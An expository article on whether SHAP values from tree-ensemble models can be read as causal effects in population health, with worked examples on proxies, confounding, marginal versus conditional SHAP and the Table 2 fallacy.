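# Reading SHAP values from tree-ensemble models as causal effects in population health

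## Tree ensembles, SHAP values and causal effects

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values divide a model's prediction for one person among the model's input variables, or features. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose predicted risk of a disease is 15%, when the average predicted risk is 10%. The five extra percentage points might break down into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. Population health researchers often compute these shares for a tree ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They average the absolute size of each feature's shares over everyone in the data and rank the features by the result. Some then describe the top-ranked features as causes of the outcome.

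That last step needs care. The SHAP value for medications could be −1 because the drugs lower the risk. It could also be −1 if the drugs do nothing but the people who take them see a doctor more often, or can afford to.

### How a tree ensemble predicts

A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of splits and predicts the same value for everyone in a group. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) grow one on the records of 270 patients, 44% of whom had heart disease. The algorithm tries every feature and every cut-point, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest prediction error in the two resulting groups. It first split the patients by the result of a thallium stress test, a scan of blood flow to the heart. Of the 56% of patients with a normal result, 22% had heart disease, compared with 74% of the rest. The algorithm then splits each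 group again the same way, and stops when the groups become too small or a further split reduces the error too little.

Single trees are easy to read and rather unreliable, since a different sample of patients can produce a very different tree. A random forest deals with this by averaging. Each of its trees grows on a random draw of people from the data, with replacement, so that any one tree uses about two-thirds of them. That helps less than one might hope if the trees resemble each other, and they will if the same strong feature wins the first split every time. So at each split the algorithm may choose only from a random subset of the features, typically a third of them or the square root of their number. For $B$ trees that each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

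$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2 .$$

Growing more trees shrinks only the term containing $B$, while making the trees less alike shrinks $\rho$. As a side effect, whenever the draw leaves out the strong feature, the tree can instead split on a weaker feature that correlates with it.

Boosting grows trees in sequence. A small tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree predicts the errors that remain, with its contribution scaled down so that no single tree dominates. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for boosting. The resulting models can have too many trees for anyone to read, which is why people want a summary. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) used 79 features to model twenty years of deaths among 14,407 Americans, and its XGBoost model had 6,765 trees, each up to four levels deep.

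The training procedure chooses splits because they separate people with different outcomes, and it uses no information about why a feature is associated with the outcome. Leist, Klee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* that some tree methods also overvalue continuous features such as age, simply because these offer more places to split.

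### Shapley's formula, worked by hand

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem about fair division: several players earn a payout together, and each should get a share that reflects their contribution. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, list the four properties that he required. The shares add up to the whole payout (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares (symmetry). A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (null player). If the game consists of separate subgames, a player's share is the sum of their shares in those subgames (additivity). Only one rule has all four properties:

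$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

For a predictive model, the players are the features, $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for a person when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula gives the average change in the expected prediction when feature $j$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the person's features one at a time.

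An invented model of lung cancer risk has two features, smoking and asbestos exposure. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair to illustrate interaction, where the joint effect of two exposures differs from the sum of their separate effects. The model predicts a risk of 2% for people with neither exposure, 4% with asbestos alone, 10% with smoking alone and 24% with both. Half the population smokes, half has been exposed to asbestos, and the two are independent, so the average prediction is 10%.

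Now explain the 24% for a smoker with asbestos exposure. If smoking comes first, the expected prediction rises from 10 to 17 (the average of 10 and 24), and asbestos then takes it from 17 to 24. That is 7 points each. If asbestos comes first, the expected prediction rises from 10 to 14 (the average of 4 and 24), and smoking adds the other 10. Averaging over the two orders gives smoking (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5 points and asbestos (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. Together they make 14, exactly the gap between this person's 24% and the average of 10%. The same steps give the shares for everybody else:

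| Person | Predicted risk | SHAP value of smoking | SHAP value of asbestos | Sum (prediction minus average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | −5.5 | −2.5 | −8 |
| Asbestos only | 4% | −8.5 | +2.5 | −6 |
| Smoking only | 10% | +5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Both | 24% | +8.5 | +5.5 | +14 |

In the table, smoking has a SHAP value of 8.5 points for one smoker and 5.5 for another, because each feature's value includes part of the interaction. The smoker without asbestos exposure has exactly the average risk but still has two large SHAP values, which cancel out. Even an exposure that a person never had has a SHAP value, because the values are relative to the average person.

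Rankings usually use the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a column with the minus signs dropped. This average is 7 points for smoking and 4 for asbestos, so smoking ranks first.

When features correlate, SHAP values depend on how one fills in the absent features. Marginal SHAP draws them from their overall distribution, and conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. The two versions agree in this example because smoking and asbestos are independent.

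### TreeSHAP and the standard plots

With 79 features there are $2^{79}$ possible groups, about $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is too many to evaluate one by one. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster method for trees. The expected prediction for one group of known features can be calculated by tracing the person's path down the tree. Where the tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the person's own branch. Where it splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that fell into each. TreeSHAP in effect does this for all groups at once by tracking what proportion of the groups of each size reaches each leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the computation grows as $TLD^2$, compared with $TLM2^M$ for the direct method on $M$ features. Because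 SHAP values are additive, the values for the whole ensemble are sums over its trees.

Lundberg and colleagues rightly stress that the results are exact, with no sampling noise. However, SHAP values describe the model, so they are just as exact when the model is badly wrong.

Published studies rely mostly on three plots to present SHAP values. An XGBoost model of blood pressure that Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues built illustrates how to read them. The model uses five features from a US health survey: age, sex, body mass index, days of drinking and days of exercise.

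The bar chart ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value. Age came first with 5.86 mm Hg, followed by body mass index and sex. This means that, on average, a person's age moved the model's prediction up or down by 5.86 mm Hg from the average prediction. SHAP values are in the units of the prediction, which for a yes-or-no outcome are often log-odds and harder to picture. The bar doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or whether it mattered a little for everyone or a lot for a few people.

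A beeswarm plot restores that information by showing each person as a dot in each feature's row. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, many medical measurements had short bars but long tails to the right, made up of a few people with results far out of range and steeply higher predicted risk.

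A dependence plot (or scatter plot) shows one feature's values on the horizontal axis and their SHAP values on the vertical axis. In the blood pressure model, ages above 50 generally had positive SHAP values. Vertical spread at a single feature value is a sign of interaction, as with the SHAP values of 8.5 and 5.5 for smokers in the table above. Systolic blood pressure also interacted with age, and a reading of 180 raised predicted mortality more at younger ages than at older ones.

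A rising curve in a plot of SHAP values for age describes how the model's output varies. It does not establish what ageing would do to a patient, though it is easily read that way. Even readings that make no causal claim can be wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a hypothetical doctor looking at a plot for age, and finds that the intuitive readings depend on assumptions about the model that may fail for complex models.

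### What a causal effect is

A causal effect is the change in an outcome that would follow from setting a variable to a different value in the world. Setting is different from seeing, and the "do" notation keeps them apart. $P(Y=1\mid A=1)$ is the risk of the outcome among people who happen to have the exposure. $P(Y=1\mid do(A=1))$ is the risk if somebody gave everyone the exposure. The causal effect on risk is

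$$P(Y=1\mid do(A=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(A=0)).$$

A causal effect is always a comparison between two actions. In an example from *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, smoking a pack of cigarettes a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs a day.

Each person therefore has two potential outcomes, one with the exposure and one without. For example, if the exposure is smoking and the outcome is a heart attack, a group of 100 people might include 5 who are "doomed" (a heart attack whether or not they smoke), 10 "causative" (only if they smoke), 1 "preventative" (only if they do not) and 84 "immune", in Igelström and colleagues' terms. There would be 15 heart attacks if everyone smoked and 6 if no one did, so the causal effect is 9 percentage points.

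No dataset contains both outcomes for the same person. Suppose 50 of the 100 smoke, including all 5 of the doomed and 5 of the causative. Then 10 of the 50 smokers (20%) have a heart attack, compared with 1 of the 50 non-smokers (2%). The observed difference is 18 percentage points, twice the causal effect. A tree ensemble that predicted 20% for smokers and 2% for non-smokers would match the observed risks exactly. As *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains, observed data alone cannot supply the distribution that would follow an intervention.

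The notation is also directional, in that setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this rule in its worked examples: if $Y$ does not cause $X$, then $P(X\mid do(Y=1))=P(X)$. Observing a fever raises the probability of an infection, but lowering the fever with a pill does not change the infection.

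### Four ways for a feature to be useful

Causal diagrams show such assumptions as a graph. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started, so the diagrams are called directed acyclic graphs. A diagram is a theory about how the data arose, so two researchers with the same data can draw different ones. Four structures come up often when people interpret predictive models.

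A **confounder** is a common cause of an exposure and the outcome. Glymour (2026) illustrates this in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* with a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones and 73.0% of large ones, while a newer, less invasive procedure cleared 86.7% and 68.8%. Surgery did better on both sizes, but the newer procedure had the higher overall success rate, 82.6% to 78.0%. This happened because doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones (270 of its 350), which are easier to clear with either treatment. In a causal diagram, arrows run from stone size to both treatment and success. Comparing the treatments within each stone size removes the distortion.

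A **proxy** predicts the outcome because it correlates with a cause, without being a cause itself. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, imagine an algorithm that predicts which heart failure patients will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may well be a useful predictor, because severe illness causes both hospitalisation and death. Nobody would conclude that keeping patients out of hospital would save their lives, because everyone knows what hospitals are for. Mistaking a proxy for a cause is much harder to spot with a blood marker or a survey question about income.

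A **mediator** lies on the path from a cause to the outcome. For example, exercise reduces the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. Glymour notes that if researchers compare only people with the same cholesterol, exercise looks less effective than it is, because the comparison leaves out its effect through cholesterol.

A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Early studies of COVID-19 relied on people who had taken a test. Healthcare workers took tests often because of their jobs, and other people took them mainly when they were seriously ill, so testing was a collider of occupation and severity. Among those tested, healthcare workers had milder disease than the rest, and their work seemed to protect them from severe COVID. This association came from who was in the sample. Data collection can therefore cause collider bias even when the analysis adjusts for nothing.

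The algorithm that grows a tree does not use these distinctions. Stone size, an earlier hospital stay, cholesterol and occupation can each separate people with different outcomes, so the algorithm can split on any of them, and each can have nonzero SHAP values. The dataset does not show which columns are causes and which are proxies, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as biology, an experiment or familiarity with how a clinic works.

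### Describing, predicting, intervening

Whether any of this is a problem depends on the study's aim. In *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) separate three aims of health research. Descriptive research characterises a population, for example by estimating the proportion of people who have diabetes. Predictive research forecasts an outcome from what is known about a person, such as which intensive care patients are likely to die within a week. Causal research estimates how outcomes would differ under an intervention, for example by comparing the number of deaths if everyone were screened for bowel cancer with the number if no one were.

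Prediction and causal estimation differ mathematically as well as in purpose. In the notation of *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), a predictive analysis estimates the function $f$ that minimises the expected loss $E[\ell(Y,f(X))]$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction falls from the outcome. In a causal analysis, the target may be $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, the average difference between two potential outcomes. Doing one of these well does not ensure doing the other well. Researchers can check a prediction against new data, but they have no comparable check for a causal estimate from observational data, because they can observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes.

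Hernán and colleagues show that prediction and causal inference can require different variables from the same database. Birthweight is an excellent feature for predicting which infants will die, and an algorithm should use it. But adjusting for birthweight is a mistake when estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant mortality, because smoking lowers birthweight. The adjustment produces a well-known paradox in which low-birthweight babies die less often if their mothers smoked, which could be misread as evidence that smoking protects them. The usual explanation is that babies who are small for some reason other than smoking often have a more dangerous condition. Birthweight is then both a mediator and a collider.

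In practice, researchers mix these aims. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur criticise the question "what are the important risk factors?" because "risk factor" can mean a cause, a predictor or some mixture, and "important" has no stated purpose. They also repeat Westreich and Greenland's warning about the "Table 2 fallacy", which is presenting every coefficient of a regression model as if it were the effect of changing that variable. No reasonable set of assumptions makes all the coefficients causal effects at the same time, since a variable that one should adjust for when studying one exposure may be a mediator when studying another. A SHAP ranking has much the same layout, with one model, one outcome and a number beside every variable, so it is tempting to misread it in the same way. The flexibility of the trees does not prevent this mistake.

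In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-creator Scott Lundberg, warn that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". The warning leaves open how much evidence a high SHAP value provides about causation. Causes often predict their effects, so a high value might be weak evidence of a cause, or strong evidence under conditions that someone could state and check. A health department with a ranked list of features and a budget for one programme needs to know which, so that it can judge what would happen if it changed a feature with a high SHAP value.

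## What a SHAP value measures, and when it could equal a causal effect

Whether a SHAP value can measure a causal effect depends on the model, the other features in it, and how the calculation fills in values for features it leaves out. An invented example with known causes lets us check the SHAP values.

Let $D$ be a person's deprivation, which follows a standard normal distribution in the population. Let $P$ be a deprivation score that an office assigned from the person's postcode. It equals $D$ plus independent noise with variance 1. The outcome, blood pressure in mm Hg above or below the population average, equals $2D$ plus noise. Lowering someone's deprivation by one unit would therefore lower their blood pressure by 2 mm Hg on average. Editing the score in the office's database would change nobody's blood pressure, so $P$ is a proxy with a causal effect of zero.

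The best possible model does not use $P$ and predicts $f(D,P)=2D$, which is 2 for a person with $D=1$ and $P=2$. The average prediction is 0, so this person's SHAP values for $D$ and $P$ must add up to 2.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features. Marginal SHAP fills these in as if the known values carried no information about them:

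$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Conditional SHAP uses that information:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

In the example, marginal and conditional SHAP differ only in the expected prediction when just $P$ is known. With marginal SHAP it is 0, because $D$ still averages 0. With conditional SHAP it is 2, because people with a score of 2 have an average deprivation of 1. In both versions, the expected prediction is 0 with nothing known, 2 with only $D$ known and 2 with both known.

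Under marginal SHAP, $D$ adds 2 whether it comes first or last, and the proxy $P$ adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 2 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, for the same model and person, whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 1.

TreeSHAP has a mode for each version. In the mode that the software labels "interventional", the user supplies a background sample of people, and the algorithm computes marginal SHAP exactly for that sample. The path-dependent mode needs no background sample, because it weights the branches by their numbers of training cases. This approximates conditional SHAP, sometimes badly. If a tree splits on $P$ and then on $D$, the case counts below the first split reflect how $D$ varies among people with similar scores. But if no tree splits on $P$, $P$ gets exactly zero. The best model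 here only needs splits on $D$, so both modes give 2 for $D$ and 0 for $P$, while the true conditional values are 1 and 1. If a study reports only that it "used TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which quantity it computed.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal SHAP is the right version. Its simplest example has two features that always take the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. Conditional SHAP splits the difference of 0.5 equally, so the second feature gets 0.25 even though the model ignores it, while marginal SHAP gives it zero.

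This is consistent with Shapley's null player property, which applies to the game $v$ and not to the model $f$. In the conditional game, the second feature changes the expected prediction.

Their main argument is causal. They separate a person's true characteristics from the numbers that somebody enters into the model, and only the entered numbers cause the model's output. Suppose one enters $x_S$ for some inputs and lets the others vary as they do in the population. The expected output is then

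$$E[\text{output}\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal formula. It requires no knowledge of how deprivation, diet or age affect each other, because the intervention happens at the keyboard. Janzing and colleagues stress that the output in this formula belongs to the algorithm and is not a property of the external world. The label "interventional" is accurate in this narrow sense and rather unfortunate in epidemiology, where an intervention would be something like a housing grant.

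Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations in 2017 and used marginal expectations as a convenient approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the definition, and attempts to improve it made it worse. They note that SHAP's tree software has since changed accordingly.

However, because marginal SHAP ignores correlations between features, it runs the model on combinations of values that almost no one has, such as a very large waist and a very low body mass index. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns that a model has had little or no training data in such regions. Two forests could make the same predictions for everyone in the population and still have different marginal SHAP values, because their predictions differ for combinations that no one has.

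Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. Lundberg and Lee are among the paper's authors. They work with linear models, for which marginal SHAP has the simple form

$$\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j),$$

the coefficient times the person's distance from the mean. Their case for being "true to the model" is a bank customer who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They trained a model of loan default, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. Features that ranked high on marginal SHAP lowered the predicted risk of default much more than features that ranked high on conditional SHAP. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, since the formula above is exactly the change that the test measures. It is also a change in the prediction, and the applicants' actual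 chance of repaying need not move at all.

To argue for being "true to the data", they use the search for genes that affect a drug response. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal SHAP, because it gave credit to causal genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal SHAP did about as well when used with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. That approach took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours.

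That result is encouraging for screening, where a false lead means only one more laboratory test. It doesn't carry over to the deprivation example, where spreading credit moves half of it from the only cause to a database variable that has no effect on the outcome. Whether spreading helps depends on which of the correlated features are causes, and that is usually what the researcher wanted to find out.

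Chen and colleagues also show that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received visible credit because it correlates with features that were. They suggest using this property to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic their developers left out. That seems sensible, but the credit given to body mass index is not evidence about the effect of body weight.

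*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP as a source of controversy. The choice matters less for causal questions than it might seem, because a causal effect concerns a change to the person, whereas marginal SHAP concerns a change to the model's inputs and conditional SHAP concerns learning something about the person. Marginal SHAP gave the right answer for deprivation, 2 and 0, because the best model happens to match the causal relationship. A different model of the same data might not match it.

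### How forests spread credit to proxies

Suppose that half the trees in a forest use only $D$ and the other half use only $P$. The trees with $D$ predict $2D$. The trees with $P$ predict $P$, the average blood pressure of people with that score. The forest averages them and predicts $D+P/2$, which is again 2 for this person. Marginal SHAP now gives 1 to deprivation and 1 to the proxy, which is correct because this forest does use $P$.

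Now suppose that the survey never measured deprivation. A model with $P$ alone predicts 2, and $P$ gets all the credit.

| Model | Prediction | Marginal SHAP of $D$, $P$ | Conditional SHAP of $D$, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, $2D$ | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Half-and-half forest, $D+P/2$ | 2 | 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.25 |
| Model without $D$, $P$ | 2 | –, 2 | –, 2 |

Throughout, the true effect of having $D=1$ instead of the average of 0 is 2 mm Hg, and the true effect of $P$ is zero. For the half-and-half forest, conditional SHAP even assigns a larger value to the proxy than to the cause.

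The half-and-half forest exaggerates something that happens in ordinary random forests. With two features, the square-root rule lets a forest consider only one at each split, so about half the splits would have to use $P$, however much better $D$ is. A real tree can split on both features and recover some of the difference, but part of the credit will usually still go to the proxy, $P$.

Predictive accuracy does little to reveal this. The half-and-half forest captures 87.5% of the variation in blood pressure that is predictable from these data. Across the population, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.80 for deprivation and 0.56 for the proxy. If the data also included an independent cause, such as lack of exercise, that raised blood pressure by 0.5 mm Hg per standard deviation, its mean absolute SHAP value would be only 0.40, even if the forest captured its effect perfectly. Lack of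 exercise would therefore rank below the proxy, a postcode score that has no effect on blood pressure.

Molnar and colleagues found the same sharing in real data. They trained a random forest to predict bicycle rentals from temperature, apparent ("feels like") temperature and humidity. The two temperatures had a correlation of 0.992. Instead of SHAP values, they used permutation importance, which is the increase in prediction error when one feature's values are shuffled. The error grew by 729 for temperature, 689 for apparent temperature and 578 for humidity. With a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only in ways that fit the other features, the figures were 285, 266 and 597, so humidity moved from last to first even though the forest was the same.

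Boosted trees usually consider every feature at every split, so in the deprivation example they would mostly choose $D$. That helps only if the data contain a good measurement of $D$. Suppose the survey recorded deprivation with an error as large as the noise in the postcode score. The two would then be equally good measures of deprivation, and the best prediction would be two-thirds of one plus two-thirds of the other. Any accurate model would give them equal weight, however much data it had. Surveys seldom measure deprivation, diet or exercise without error, so I expect this is usually the case.

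### When a dependence curve is a causal effect curve

Under some conditions a model's output does describe the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, derive them for the partial dependence plot, an older relative of the SHAP dependence plot. To draw one, set a feature to some value for everyone in the data, average the model's predictions, and repeat for other values. For feature $j$, with $X_{-j}$ for all the others, the curve is

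$$PD_j(x_j)=E\bigl[f(x_j,X_{-j})\bigr].$$

This is also the marginal $v(S)$ when $j$ is the only known feature. Zhao and Hastie noticed that it has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, with which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had expressed causal effects in terms of observational data:

$$E[Y\mid do(X_j=x_j)]=\int E[Y\mid X_j=x_j,\,X_{-j}=x_{-j}]\;dP(x_{-j}).$$

The two are equal if the model's predictions match the true average outcome for every combination of features, and if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. To satisfy it, the other features must block every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into feature $j$, so that there is no unmeasured confounding. None of them may be a consequence of feature $j$, which excludes mediators.

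Including a collider in the model can violate the criterion. Suppose one unmeasured variable affects both the exposure and a feature $C$, and another affects both $C$ and the outcome. Including $C$ opens a path between the exposure and the outcome that would otherwise be closed, so including every available column is not a safe way to control for confounding. The data must also contain people at each exposure level across the range of the other features. Otherwise, the average depends on the model's predictions for combinations of features that the data lack.

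The postcode score $P$ shows why each requirement is needed. Deprivation, $D$, is the only confounder of $P$ and blood pressure. The best model includes $D$, which blocks the back-door path, and predicts accurately, so its partial dependence curve for $P$ is correctly flat. The half-and-half forest also includes $D$ but is not accurate enough, and its curve rises by 0.5 mm Hg per point. In the model without $D$, deprivation is an unmeasured confounder, and the curve rises by 1 mm Hg per point.

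The example can be extended to include a mediator, with half of deprivation's effect running through body weight. Weight $M$ now equals $D$ plus noise, and blood pressure equals $D+M$ plus noise. Lowering deprivation by one unit still lowers blood pressure by 2 mm Hg, but a perfectly accurate model that uses $D$ and $M$ has a slope of 1 for $D$. The marginal SHAP value of $D=1$ is also 1, because it leaves out deprivation's effect through weight.

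Zhao and Hastie applied the method to data from 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They fitted three kinds of tree ensemble. The curves were roughly flat until nitric oxides reached a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. To read this causally, they had to assume that pollution causes none of the other features and that those features block all the back-door paths. They say these assumptions are subjective. They also leave open whether the drop is an effect of pollution or leftover confounding, which can't be determined from the three models.

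SHAP needs more than a partial dependence curve does. If the model is additive, so that each feature contributes separately and nothing interacts, the step is small:

$$\phi_j=PD_j(x_j)-E\bigl[PD_j(X_j)\bigr].$$

The marginal SHAP value is then the curve's height at the person's feature value minus the curve's average height. If the curve is causal, the difference between two people's SHAP values for that feature is also a causal effect.

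When features interact, the formula uses $v(S)$ for every group of features $S$, and each $v(S)$ must equal the expected outcome after an intervention on the whole group. The back-door criterion has to hold for every group. It holds if no feature causes another, no unmeasured variable causes both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome causes no feature. Features may be correlated if the correlation comes from a shared background cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which builds a causal diagram into the calculation, likewise finds that for linear models its values equal the marginal ones when two features share a confounder and differ when one causes the other. Few health datasets come close to meeting these conditions. For example, age affects blood pressure and income affects smoking, and models routinely include all four.

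Even when every condition holds, a SHAP value is not the effect of an exposure on a person. In the invented lung cancer model, suppose smoking and asbestos exposure are independent, unconfounded causes. Smoking raises the risk of someone exposed to asbestos from 4% to 24%, an effect of 20 percentage points, but the SHAP value of smoking for a smoker with that exposure is only 8.5. This is partly because SHAP compares the person with the population, half of whom smoke, rather than with a non-smoker. Subtracting the SHAP value for a non-smoker exposed to asbestos, −8.5, gives 17. This is still below 20 because Shapley's formula attributes part of the interaction between the two exposures to asbestos. For people without asbestos exposure, the same subtraction gives 11, but the true effect is 8. These errors cancel across the population, where the SHAP differences and the true effects both average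 14.

Rankings can also place a rare exposure with a large effect below a common one with a small effect. If an exposure adds $\beta$ to the risk of anyone who has it, and a proportion $p$ of people have it, its mean absolute SHAP value is $2p(1-p)\beta$. An exposure that adds 14 percentage points but affects 1% of people scores 0.28, while one that adds a single point but affects half the population scores 0.5. A health department might reasonably want that weighting for some decisions, but it does not rank exposures by the size of their effects.

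### The Table 2 fallacy

Interpreting a SHAP ranking causally means treating the values of all the features as causal at once, rather than just one, as can also happen with the coefficients in a regression table. Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the Table 2 fallacy after the table in which papers usually print their adjusted estimates.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking might affect both, so the researchers adjust for them:

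$$\log\text{-odds of stroke}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{HIV}+\beta_2\,\text{smoking}+\beta_3\,\text{age}.$$

In the causal diagram, age affects smoking, both affect HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. If the diagram and the model are correct, $\beta_1$ is the total effect of HIV on stroke. But $\beta_2$ leaves out any effect of smoking through HIV, and $\beta_3$ leaves out any effect of age through smoking or HIV, so the three coefficients are not the same kind of effect even though they appear in one column.

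The problem is worse if an unmeasured variable affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV is still valid, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path through that variable, but the estimate for smoking is now confounded. The estimate for age is also biased, because age and the unmeasured variable both affect smoking, and adjusting for smoking links them. The researchers cannot fix this by leaving smoking out, because they need to adjust for it to estimate the effect of HIV.

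The fallacy applies directly to SHAP values from a linear model. Each marginal SHAP value is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, so each bar in the ranking is a coefficient multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean. If $\beta_2$ reflects only a direct effect, so does the bar for smoking, and if $\beta_3$ is biased, so is the bar for age. A tree ensemble has no coefficients, but it also predicts the outcome from all the features together, so its curve for smoking, however flexible, still leaves out the path through HIV. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* advises stroke researchers that the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting, but a SHAP bar chart includes all of these variables by design.

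Measures of social position are especially hard to interpret. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers models that include several of them, such as education, income and occupation. If each coefficient is read as the effect of what is unique to that measure, no coefficient represents what the measures share, which may be the core of social position. A SHAP chart could likewise split one large influence across three medium-sized bars. Molnar and colleagues recommend interpreting dependent features jointly, which is easy with SHAP values because they can be added up for each person. In the deprivation example, $D$ and $P$ total 2 under every model. That total is more stable than its parts, but it doesn't show which of the two a programme should try to change.

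In *Table 2 Fallacy in Descriptive Epidemiology*, Dharma, Fu and Chaiton (2023) argue that many studies aim only to describe which variables are most strongly associated with an outcome. They say researchers put every variable into one regression because they lack a better tool, and the odds ratios then look like effects. They see machine learning as an alternative, because a ranking by variable importance would answer the descriptive question without reporting odds ratios that could be mistaken for effects.

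They demonstrate this with data on 1,414 LGBTQ+ people aged 16 to 29 in Ontario and Quebec, using about 70 possible predictors of alcohol abuse. Their importance score comes from partial dependence curves, not SHAP, but the logic is similar. The random forest ranked openness about one's identity, age and internalised homophobia highly, while a neural network ranked cannabis use, cocaine use and suicidality highly. Only adverse childhood experiences appeared in the top ten for both models. The random forest tended to pick continuous variables, and the lasso categorical ones.

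The argument holds when someone uses a ranking only to generate hypotheses, since that use involves no causal error, and Dharma and colleagues say that they do not advocate over-reliance on machine learning for causal inference. But the fallacy is to read a result as a causal effect, and a reader can do that about as readily with a bar as with an odds ratio. Dharma and colleagues themselves describe the neural network's curve in causal terms, writing that higher levels of childhood adversity "increased the risk for alcohol abuse".

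The method is also less purely descriptive than they suggest. They object that regression describes a world where all else is equal, when description should cover the world as it is. But a partial dependence curve also varies one variable while the others keep their distribution. The best model of blood pressure gives the postcode score a flat curve and an importance of zero, even though blood pressure is 1 mm Hg higher for each extra point on the score. A descriptive study should surely report that difference, and simple group averages would show it better. The rankings also depend on the algorithm as much as on the young people when two algorithms have only one variable in common in their top tens.

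### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP values can fail to describe a model's local behaviour, meaning whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature of one person changed a little. The discussion so far has assumed that SHAP values do describe how the model behaves.

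Their main theorem covers any method with two properties, and marginal SHAP has both. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency property under another name. Linearity means that, in a model without interactions, a feature's value depends only on that feature's own part of the model. Suppose someone uses the SHAP values to decide between two possible local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. For a sufficiently rich class of models,

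$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on SHAP values can promise to do better than guessing.

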